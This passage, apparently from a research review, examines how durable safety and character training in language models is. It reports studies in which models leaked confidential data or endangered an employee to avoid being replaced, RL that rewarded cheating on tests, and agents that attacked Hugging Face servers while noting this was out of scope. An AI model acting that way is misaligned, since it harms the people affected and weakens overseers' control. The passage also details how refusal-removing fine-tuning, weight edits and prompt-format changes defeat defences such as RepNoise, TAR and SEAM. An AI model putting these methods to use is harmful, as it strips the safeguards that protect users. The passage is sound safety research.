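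The harmful share of the data matters most when a company runs the fine-tuning and screens what customers upload, because a small share is harder to notice. The share alone doesn't determine the amount of harmful data, since ten harmful examples could be an entire dataset or a thousandth of one. It also depends on whether researchers count conversations or tokens. In the 400-conversation experiment, the harmless conversations were longer, so when 20% of the conversations were harmful, harmful answers made up only 7% of the tokens the model learned from.

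None of these units measures what the examples contain, so a figure such as 300 examples means little without a description of the dataset. Tian and colleagues trained copies of a coding model on three sets of 300 harmful examples and then asked for malicious code. Two of the sets were about cyberattacks, and the third contained general harmful instructions. The general set raised the attack success rate most on all three tests, to between 92% and 98%.

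### Refusal training against a newer method

The experiment with 400 conversations is useful because it varies the amount of harmful data, including a run with none. It compares Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has ordinary refusal training, with four models given a newer kind of safety training. The newer method uses a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. The researchers started with a copy of Llama 3 without its refusals and trained an adapter until the probe stopped detecting harm in the model's answers, updating the probe as the model changed.

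The resulting models gave much less harmful help, but they almost never refused openly. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one treated "bomb" as slang for "delicious" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This is not character training, but comparing these models with ones trained to refuse raises the same measurement problem, because the two kinds avoid harm in different ways.

The researchers then trained every model on the same conversations and repeated each attack with three random seeds. They scored the answers to 40 dangerous requests with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 measure of harmfulness that Hossain and colleagues also use. The table compares Llama with the probe-trained model that held up best against harmful data.

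| Harmful conversations out of 400 | Harmful share of tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 160 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 240 | 32% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 320 | 55% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

With 80 or more harmful conversations, all five models scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Llama's score was already at its highest with 80. The experiment tested no amounts between 0 and 80, so it shows only that the amount needed to remove Llama's refusals lies somewhere in that range. The older results with ten to 100 examples suggest that testing more amounts within that range would show where the score rises.

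Fine-tuning on harmless data reversed the ranking. Llama kept almost all of its refusals, while all four probe-trained models lost their safety. Those models were built from a copy of Llama without refusals, which had scored 0.76 under an earlier version of the same judge, so the probe-trained model in the table kept essentially none of what its safety training had added. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new safety came from a small adapter on top of a model that otherwise complied, and that any further training overrode it. If they are right, character training may have the same weakness, since Maiya and colleagues also taught character through adapters, though to models that already refused.

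After fine-tuning on harmful data, the probe-trained model did slightly better than Llama. The published spreads are wide, but they seem to describe variation between requests, since the models also have them before fine-tuning. If so, the difference of 0.20 at 80 harmful conversations has a standard error of about 0.06 and is probably real, while the difference of 0.07 at 400 could be chance. A developer would count both models as failures at either amount of data.

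### Safeguards that failed a second test

Some defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. To investigate how such a gap arises, Qi and colleagues retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, on the models their developers had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which the developers had claimed both defences could withstand.

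RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. Its developers reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run of the attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one under the same attack.

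They then repeated the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own, keeping the main settings the same. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the defended model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Because those examples contained none of the harmful information that RepNoise is meant to erase, the model must still have had it.

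The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested is meant to keep a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology at 25%, the level of guessing, rather than preserve refusals. Its developers tested it against 28 fine-tuning attacks and claimed that it resisted them for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks with five seeds each. The most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the original Llama 3 8B. The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other reached about 45%. Their figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so they were accurate reports of single runs, but results varied widely between runs of the same attack.

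Other small changes defeated TAR. The attack succeeded almost every time with a different learning-rate schedule. The defence seems to have relied partly on making the first steps of an attack unstable, which gave no protection against training that was stable from the start. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the hazardous knowledge.

Changing the prompt format was enough to get around the safeguards in TAR's first release, even without fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues put the test questions into the model's usual chat format and read its full answers instead of checking which letter it ranked highest. Accuracy was above 45%, which showed that the model had scored poorly on the original test because it failed to answer in that format, not because it lacked the knowledge.

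A second release fixed this weakness, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Other tests of TAR also found a loss of general ability. In the earlier version of their paper, Qi and colleagues also report that the second release answered 32% of the requests on one benchmark of general harmful requests, compared with 22% for the undefended model. Training the model to lose one kind of knowledge had apparently weakened its ordinary refusals.

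TAR's headline result was an average over the 28 attacks, which made the defence look stronger than it was. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, although TAR's developers had found that LoRA largely broke the defence. The most effective attacks therefore made up 7% of the average, but a real attacker could have chosen one of them.

### Variation between runs and judges

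Chance affects ordinary models too. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model trained for four passes on the same data answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests caused by a choice that researchers don't normally report.

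Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. The results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average when the researchers increased the randomness in word choice, but results from different seeds overlapped so much that someone who had fine-tuned only one model could have concluded the opposite.

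A budget to failure is therefore a range of values. If the threshold were 78% harmful answers, the Llama model in that extreme case would have failed after four passes with one seed but not with another. A study comparing two models should give both the same number of runs, whether it reports the smallest budget over many seeds or a typical one, because the worst of five runs will usually look worse than a single run even if the models are equally durable.

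The choice of judge can also change the ranking. Many older tests detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, because phrase matching misses refusals by fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on each model's style. Phrase matching would be especially likely to miss refusals by character-trained models, which may decline in a sarcastic or affectionate voice without using any standard phrases.

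Phrase matching can also count too many refusals. After fine-tuning a model on malicious code, Tian and colleagues examined 100 harmful requests for which the model was at least 60% likely to begin its answer with a refusal. In 74 cases, it went on to provide harmful content. Because of the fine-tuning, the model no longer reliably kept refusing after it started to, so a search for an apology would have recorded many of the harmful answers as safe.

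### Recognising harm without refusing

Tian and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning that removes refusals also makes a model forget which requests are harmful. They used three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two versions of Llama 3. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 8%, 25% and 31% of a set of harmful requests about hacking. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98%.

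The researchers then trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations at the end of the request, before the answer began. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. In the later layers of all three fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, close to its value before the attack.

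This shows that the information was still there, but not that the models still used it in the same way. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of each model, so a probe could succeed even if the information had moved. It probably had, because the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54 degrees across five models. A probe can also succeed by detecting the topic or vocabulary of harmful requests rather than anything like a judgment that they are wrong. Zhao and colleagues had earlier used a different method and found that an internal harmfulness signal barely changed after similar training, which makes the result more convincing.

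Harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability that the five models would open an answer to a harmful request with a refusal, from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the models refused 59% on average, up from 4% before the fine-tuning. The reason for this increase is unclear, but it shows that the fine-tuning did not remove the ability to refuse. The fine-tuning seems to have broken the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

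This may explain why so little fine-tuning is needed to remove refusals, since the model can stop refusing without forgetting anything. Better recognition of harm would make little difference, because recognition largely survives the attack. To help, character training would have to give the model a stronger or more varied connection between seeing that a request is harmful and declining it.

The connection is also fairly easy to maintain when the defender controls the training. Tian and colleagues' defence keeps the model's responses to eight fixed harmful prompts close to a refusal at every training step. After the same 300 harmful examples and 600 steps, the average attack success rate was 23% with the defence and 95% without it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The amount of harmful fine-tuning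 needed to remove a model's refusals can therefore vary greatly depending on who runs the training.

### Tampering that needs no training

Anyone with a model's weights can also suppress refusals without any training, either by editing the weights directly or by starting the model's answer with a few compliant words. Dombrowski and colleagues found that editing the weights took less computation than fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

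This limits what we can learn from a fine-tuning budget, because an attacker can choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. Suppose a defence raises the number of harmful examples needed from 50 to 10,000. If a direct edit still removes the refusals with fewer resources than training on 50 examples, an attacker with the weights is no worse off than before. Comparing the two kinds of attack also requires a unit that applies to both, such as computation, money or working time, because an edit takes no training steps.

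*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested these methods on models protected by either TAR, this time trained to preserve refusals, or SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, direct editing raised the attack success rate from 13% to 85% with no defense, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

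These figures show the best case for the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. When they chose a single version in advance, SEAM's rate was still 58%, but TAR's was only 6%, barely above its starting point. This is strong evidence that an attacker with few resources can defeat SEAM, but TAR kept much of its protection on this test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that similar methods greatly increased harmful answers from three other open models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. It recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before a model's release.

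A fine-tuning budget is still a useful measure when an attacker's only access is through fine-tuning, such as a customer who can upload training data to a company's service but can't access the weights. It is also the right measure of accidental damage by people who only want to teach a model something new.

For open models, which safety training looks more durable can depend on the attack. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also applied a direct edit to its models. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had come through harmless fine-tuning almost unchanged, went from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.76. The probe-trained model that had lost all its safety under the same fine-tuning only went from 0.13 to 0.17. This may be because the edit removes refusals, and the probe-trained models hardly ever refuse. The paper cautions that its attacks were not adapted to the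 new training, so a method aimed at the way these models avoid harm might do much better.

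## Harmful fine-tuning and weight edits on character-trained models

Researchers have attacked character-trained models in some of the same ways as refusal-trained ones, but they have usually measured different outcomes. In the two main fine-tuning experiments, researchers fine-tuned character-trained models on bad advice and then tested for emergent misalignment in other subjects. Neither experiment reported an attack success rate. The results therefore show how well a model's general good conduct holds up, but not whether the model would still refuse to help someone build a weapon.

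### Eleven personas after bad advice

In *Context Awareness*, a study from early 2026, Birardi and colleagues attacked eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained. These include good, loving, humorous, mathematical, sycophantic and sarcastic personas, and one that is deliberately malicious. The baselines were Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without character training.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of three datasets: reckless financial advice, harmful medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Each run made one pass through the data. They then asked every copy eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected 50 answers to each, for a total of 1,200 answers per persona across the three datasets. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted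 scores of 30 or below as critically misaligned. They excluded a fourth dataset, of insecure code, from the main results because every model still scored above 94 after training on it.

For one question, the models had to give three philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs. The original Qwen gave a balanced answer that scored about 95. After fine-tuning on financial advice, it described humans as "just temporary stepping stones" and scored about 20. After the same fine-tuning, the good persona still predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence, but it expressed hope that humans and AI could both thrive, and scored about 70.

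On Qwen, 84 of the baseline's 1,200 answers (7.0%) were critically misaligned. Every persona had a lower rate, from 4.4% for the humorous one to 6.0% for the malicious one. The personas' average scores were also close together, between 84.6 and 85.8, compared with 80.0 for the baseline. Which persona the model had seemed to make little difference overall, although it mattered more within single datasets. After fine-tuning on medical advice, which did the most damage, the humorous persona's rate was 8.8%, compared with 13.0% for the baseline. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the mathematical and nonchalant personas had rates of 5.2% and 4.8%, slightly worse than the baseline's 4.5%.

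On Llama, the choice of persona made a large difference. None of the good persona's 1,200 answers scored 50 or below, and none of the loving persona's did either. The sarcastic persona averaged 65.9, far below the baseline's 85.0, and 17.2% of its answers were critically misaligned. On Qwen, the sarcastic persona averaged 85.4 and did about as well as the others.

One possible reason is that sarcasm and emergent misalignment involve some of the same internal features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning that made them misaligned. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Amplifying a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of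 the time. Training a model to be sarcastic may therefore strengthen some of these features before an attacker fine-tunes it, though this doesn't explain why Qwen was unaffected.

The judge may also have had trouble with the sarcastic persona's tone, since it had to decide whether a sarcastic model's harmful proposals were ironic or sincere. Birardi noticed that Llama's worst answers were sneering and repetitive, with many starting with phrases such as "Oh yes". Qwen's worst answers were often not sarcastic at all and recommended things like authoritarian rule. Birardi suggested repeating the test with a constitution that allows irony but rules out contempt and any endorsement of harm.

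The result for the malicious persona is harder to interpret because the test barely detected its malice even before the attack. It had scored 98.1 on the same eight questions, in a smaller test of 80 answers. Its constitution describes taking quiet pleasure in causing harm and preferring subtle influence to open hostility. The training had clearly changed the model, since the Qwen version's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, had fallen from 54.7% to 35.6%.

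The malicious persona's rate of 6.0% after the attack shows that it was slightly less likely than the baseline to become openly villainous, which its constitution had already instructed it to avoid. The result does not show whether the model had become safer, because the test could not detect the harm it was trained to do.

### Would any extra training do the same?

A simpler explanation for the similar results on Qwen is that any additional training might make a model slower to change later, whatever that training taught. The personas had been through DPO and a further round of SFT that the baseline never received. If extra training alone protected them, the same amount of training on writing recipes might have worked just as well.

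This objection is stronger because emergent misalignment can appear late in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Birardi and colleagues compared their models after a single pass through the data. If character training only slowed the learning of bad advice, the personas would have looked protected because they had learned less of it by then. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds, so confirming small differences between personas requires repeated training runs.

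Birardi accepted the objection and proposed a neutral-content control, which would use the same training process with a constitution that contains no moral content, only traits such as "I respond to questions when asked". Another control would replace character training with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of similar size. Birardi described this work as at an early stage, and the published study includes neither control. Without them, the Qwen results can't be used to separate the effect of character from the effect of additional training.

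Extra training may still explain part of the protection, but on Llama the content of the training clearly mattered too. The personas had all been through the same process, but after the attack their rates of critically misaligned answers ranged from zero to 17.2%.

The researchers also tested constitutions of their own on Qwen. One taught the model to distinguish between training examples, users' requests and its own stable values, but contained nothing about being good. After the attacks, 7.9% of this model's answers were critically misaligned, slightly more than the baseline's 7.0%. A version that combined similar traits with those of the good persona had the lowest rate in the study, 3.8%. This suggests that how well the training protects a model depends on the constitution's content. But each rate comes from only about 240 answers, so 3.8% is just nine misaligned answers. The first constitution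 also gave a higher average score than the baseline, 83.6 against 80.0, which fits the idea that extra training helps a little by itself.

Khursheed and colleagues' results support the objection. They used RL to reward gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests and found that character training slowed the change in behaviour. It slowed the change about as much when the constitution left out the rule against harm. That constitution still contained the other four rules, including honesty, so this was not a control with neutral content. But the rule most directly opposed to the new behaviour does not seem to have caused the delay.

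Birardi and colleagues prefer a different explanation. Character training applies each trait in many situations, which they think teaches a model to recognise different kinds of message. The model could then treat bad financial advice as a feature of one task, whereas an ordinary model would take it as evidence about its own character. This explanation resembles Marks and colleagues' view of training as evidence about the Assistant, but adds that a model can learn to discount some of that evidence.

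They also looked for supporting evidence in Qwen's activations. They compared the baseline's activations before and after the attack, used the difference as a "misalignment direction", and measured how far other models moved along it during the same fine-tuning. The good persona moved more slowly than the baseline and stopped earlier, in every layer. This shows that the persona's internal response to the attack differed from the baseline's, but not why, since other kinds of extra training might have the same effect. The measurement also favours the persona because the baseline's change defined the direction, so a persona that went wrong in a different way would appear to have moved less.

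Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the good persona does more than delay the drop in score. On the financial data, the baseline's average score fell to about 50 and levelled off, while the good persona's stayed between 85 and 90. If the persona were only slowing the learning, its score should have kept falling. The main experiment found a much smaller gap on the same dataset, of 4 to 9 points, so the two experiments probably used different training settings. The levelling off needs checking over longer runs.

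In that experiment, the researchers also tested a way to protect a model without character training. They added a second turn to each example of bad advice, in which the original model reflected on whether the answer had been appropriate. With these reflections, the baseline levelled off between 75 and 80. Like Tian and colleagues' defence, this helps only when the defender controls the training.

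### Reinforcement learning toward beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar attack on a model that had learned good conduct through RL. In its RL data, 5% rewarded their fifteen beneficial traits, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers fine-tuned both this model and a model from before the RL stage to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

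| Evaluation | Fall without the RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two evaluations test medical advice, which the attack targeted. The RL reduced the average fall by only 0.07 on these, compared with 0.26 on the other three. The model without the RL lost about as much outside medicine as within it, while the damage to the model with it was mostly within medicine. This fits the argument that breadth protects a model better than it fits the argument that a single persona controls the model's behavior in every area.

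Khursheed and colleagues describe the baseline in this result as compute-matched, meaning that it had the same amount of training, but it had not been through the RL stage at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of RL might entrench a model's existing behaviour. Since 95% of the RL data was not specifically about beneficial traits, the objection that extra training could explain the result is at least as serious here as it is for the personas.

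They had already trained two models that could have helped to answer it. One had the same amount of RL but used only the standard mixture. The other used the same conversations as the beneficial-trait model but rewarded general helpfulness in them. The second model did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health evaluations, whereas rewarding beneficial traits significantly improved seven, so the reward was responsible for the original gains in behaviour. The published fine-tuning comparison includes neither model, so it doesn't establish whether the reward was also responsible for the durability of those gains.

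Jagadeesh and colleagues did use the compute-matched baseline in a test with hostile prompts. They began conversations with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser, then scored the models on five health and mental health evaluations. The baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. With an instruction that encouraged forbidden answers about mental health, the baseline's score fell by 0.211 and the beneficial-trait model's by 0.032. An instruction to give careful medical advice improved both models by nearly the same amount, so the beneficial-trait model had not simply learned to ignore instructions about its role.

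These results are the study's best evidence that the content of training makes good behaviour more durable, because the amount of training was the same. But the results concern prompts, and a model that resists a hostile prompt won't necessarily resist harmful fine-tuning.

More frequent refusals do not fully explain the improvements. The beneficial-trait model refused 23.9% of the time on alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the compute-matched baseline. But on questions that neither model refused, the beneficial-trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. This raises the question of how much of its good conduct would remain if someone removed its refusals.

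### Removing refusals from a model with trained values

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that had begun learning their values during pretraining. They had another model insert a short first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining collection. Each comment responds to its document in light of a 35-article constitution on subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy.

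The researchers trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in the last stage, and a third in both. Two baselines were trained without the comments, and one of these also learned nothing from harmful documents. All five then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety.

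This comparison is fairer than most because every version had the same refusal training. But the baselines also had some character training, since the SFT answers expressed the constitution's values. The experiment therefore compares teaching values from the start of pretraining with teaching them only near the end.

The versions that saw comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution best and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas from another benchmark, such as whether an AI should hide what it is from someone who asks. The version that saw comments only in the last stage resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the version that saw them throughout pretraining but not again in the last stage. However, it did no better than the baselines in the dilemmas. A model can therefore become better at refusing without acquiring the values that refusals are supposed to express.

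The researchers then disrupted the models' refusals in two ways. In the first, they edited each model's weights to remove its refusal direction. For each model, they chose the layer used to calculate that direction to maximize compliance with harmful requests while keeping answers to harmless ones coherent. In the second, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the usual chat format with a plain transcript that opened with five factual questions and their answers, including one about the capital of France.

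Changing the format and editing the weights both made every model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the models trained on the comments lost the most resistance. Their values held up better. Changing the format hardly affected the models' answers to questions about the constitution or the dilemmas. Editing the weights made these answers worse, but the versions that had seen comments throughout pretraining still gave the best ones. Neither change affected the models' general abilities.

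Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. An edit that destroyed refusals left much of the models' preference for good actions in place, which supports this conclusion in one sense. But the edit targeted the refusal direction, so it was likely to damage refusals most. An attacker who wanted to change a model's values could look for a direction that represents them, and this experiment doesn't show how well the values would survive that attack.

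The way the researchers measured values also limits the conclusion. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they can answer freely. A model that prefers the honest option on such a question may not act honestly in a conversation. The edited models, for example, still favoured good actions on the tests while helping with harmful requests, so the surviving values provided little protection against misuse.

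The lead on the value tests isn't evidence of high retention either, because the versions that saw comments throughout pretraining had started ahead. Starting levels have the opposite effect on the refusal results, because the models with the strongest refusals could lose the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that these models may also have lost more because a clearer internal representation of harm may give an attacker a clearer direction to remove.

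Refusals and values also differed in a similar way after further training on chemistry lessons with no harmful content. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it, depending on the model. Seeing the comments throughout pretraining gave no clear protection against this. Scores on the value tests also fell in every model, but the versions that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still scored higher than the others.

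### Models trained never to refuse

Helpful-only models provide another way to separate refusals from character. Developers train these models to comply with every request, mainly to test for dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. If refusals were mainly what kept a model well behaved, a helpful-only model should behave badly in general.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Its developers had removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but these were confined to a few narrow areas. For example, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. It showed no general tendency to behave badly across the other questions.

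The researchers then fine-tuned both this model and the ordinary safety-trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so refusal training had little effect on vulnerability to emergent misalignment in this experiment. The better character-trained models in the persona study did gain some protection from a similar attack. This favours character training, but the two studies used different models and data, and the ordinary chat models in the persona study had received other training besides refusal training.

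How developers remove refusals can also affect a model's character. In earlier work that Khursheed and colleagues cite, researchers used SFT and RL to train Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. The resulting models were somewhat misaligned in other ways too. SFT on the same amount of harmless data did not have this effect, so the content of the training mattered in this case. The models very often expressed regret when users asked about their harmful answers, and still described compliance as wrong.

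The researchers then added character training, using a constitution for an assistant that complies with every request. These models remained willing to answer harmful requests, but they showed less emergent misalignment, and those also trained with SDF rarely expressed regret. A consistent character had improved their general behavior without restoring their refusals. A durability study could therefore find that a model's character survived an attack even though the model now helped anyone who asked for a weapon.

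Refusals and character were not completely separate. In one test, a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else. Ordinary models almost always offered sympathy before answering. Many helpful-only models, including a version of Haiku with the new character training, answered without mentioning the user's situation. Instructing them to show empathy restored only some of the warmth.

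## Whether trained character survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after giving it a character, for example with RL on mathematics and coding, and their customers may fine-tune it on their own documents. Most of this later training has nothing to do with the model's values, and the risk is wash-out, in which a trained behaviour fades during training on unrelated, harmless data. Some later training works directly against the values, often by accident. If a coding exercise has badly written tests, RL can reward a model for cheating on them even though its constitution forbids cheating. Khursheed and colleagues call this opposing RL and suggest it may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face after noting in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

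A study of durability has to test harmless training and opposing RL separately.

### Model spec midtraining

The clearest test of wash-out uses models trained with model spec midtraining, a method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026. It adds a stage of SDF between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the model trains on documents that explain its constitution before it trains on example conversations. The documents are meant to clarify what the examples leave ambiguous, such as which value explains a preference for certain cheeses.

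For a more serious test, they wrote a constitution about self-preservation that uses Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning data were short conversations. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could leak confidential data or endanger an employee to try to prevent this. With both stages of training, the rate of such behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations with written-out reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

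The documents also cut the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. Li and colleagues ran all these tests straight after training, so their results show how widely the behaviour spread but not how long it would last.

### A test of wash-out

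In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, published two months later, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested how long the effect lasts. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released, one trained with midtraining and fine-tuning and the other with fine-tuning alone. They gave both the same further SFT on ordinary instructions and measured how often each model chose to leak data or let someone die.

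Both models drifted back towards the behaviour of the original Qwen. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original, and the midtrained one had lost 39%. With the original Qwen as the floor, their retention was 0.12 and 0.61.

The gap is large, but it comes from one training run per model. The midtrained model had also received more training, and there was no control trained on neutral content. The models also started from different levels. In a separate measurement before the later training, the midtrained model misbehaved 4.3% of the time and the other model 12.3%. The retention measure accounts for this difference, but the average combines mixed effects, since midtraining had eliminated leaks but slightly raised the rate of letting someone die.

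The data used for the extra training also matters. Qwen itself wrote the answers, apparently before it was trained on the new character. Although the subjects were harmless and unrelated to that character, the model was in effect learning to imitate its own earlier answers, which may remove a character faster than training on, say, a customer's legal documents would. As the character faded, the same training also reversed damage to the model's abilities, restoring its score on GPQA, a hard science test, after fine-tuning on another model's answers had lowered it.

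*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. If the effect is general, anything taught late in training is less likely to last, and teaching values earlier, through documents, is a reasonable response.

Developers can also change the order of training. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the character data from the start, the model kept its science score and misbehaved 4% of the time. In an earlier run, they added such answers after the character training, and the misbehavior rate rose to 41%, about the same as in the original model. The two runs differed in other ways, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

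Later training eroded the behaviour more when it continued training the same LoRA adapter than when it added a new adapter or updated all the weights. Character taught through an adapter survived later training about as well as character taught by updating all the weights. This is somewhat reassuring for the many studies that teach character through adapters, although most of these comparisons also rest on single runs.

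In the same project, two models appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points when tested in different sessions, but by 0.2 points when tested together. In a wash-out study that tests a model in March and again in June, researchers could easily mistake that kind of variation for a change in character.

### The same data with different training objectives

Harmless training can cause different amounts of drift, even when the data is the same. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and other chat models on tasks such as mathematics problems, using six training objectives. They measured drift by asking the models personality questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and recording the probability of answers that fit those traits.

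With small amounts of data, the models hardly changed. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, drift became clear under ordinary SFT, under DPO, and under inoculation prompting, in which some of the training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a habit. Two other objectives produced no significant drift at any amount. One adds a penalty to the usual loss for moving away from the starting model:

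loss = SFT loss + λ D(p, p₀)

Here D measures how far the model's predictions p have moved from the starting model's predictions p₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other objective, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines SFT on a preferred answer r with a term that makes r more likely than a rejected answer h:

loss = SFT loss − λ log σ( log p(r|x) − log p(h|x) )

The result for the penalty is easier to interpret. ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so it included some safety training that SFT did not. This can't fully explain the result, because DPO also used such pairs and still drifted.

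None of these models had been through character training of the kind this report describes. They had the default personality of a commercial chat model, and the study shows only that this personality can shift in one respect. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable. Even so, anyone reporting that a character survived a given number of training tokens should also give the training objective, since 800,000 tokens can cause visible drift under one objective and none under another. That is also a small amount of training compared with the 100 million tokens used for instruction tuning in one of the studies below.

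### Reasoning training after documents

Companies usually follow midtraining with a much larger stage of RL on reasoning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, Korbak and colleagues tested whether the effects of midtraining survive this stage. They trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

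On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well in most cases, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agent tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training.

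This result is discouraging but indirect evidence about character training. The documents were stories about AIs in general, not explanations of the model's own constitution, and no conversations followed to teach the model to act on them. Li and colleagues had found that documents and conversations worked much better together than either did alone.

The study does expose a problem with measuring retention. Scores on almost all the chat tests improved during RL, including those of the copy with no special documents. If researchers had followed only the copy trained on good AIs, they would have seen its behaviour improve and might have credited its character. When later training changes behaviour by itself, the floor has to move too:

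retention(c) = (B(c) − F(c)) / (B(0) − F(0))

F(c) is the rate of safe behaviour in a model that skipped the character training but received the same amount c of later training.

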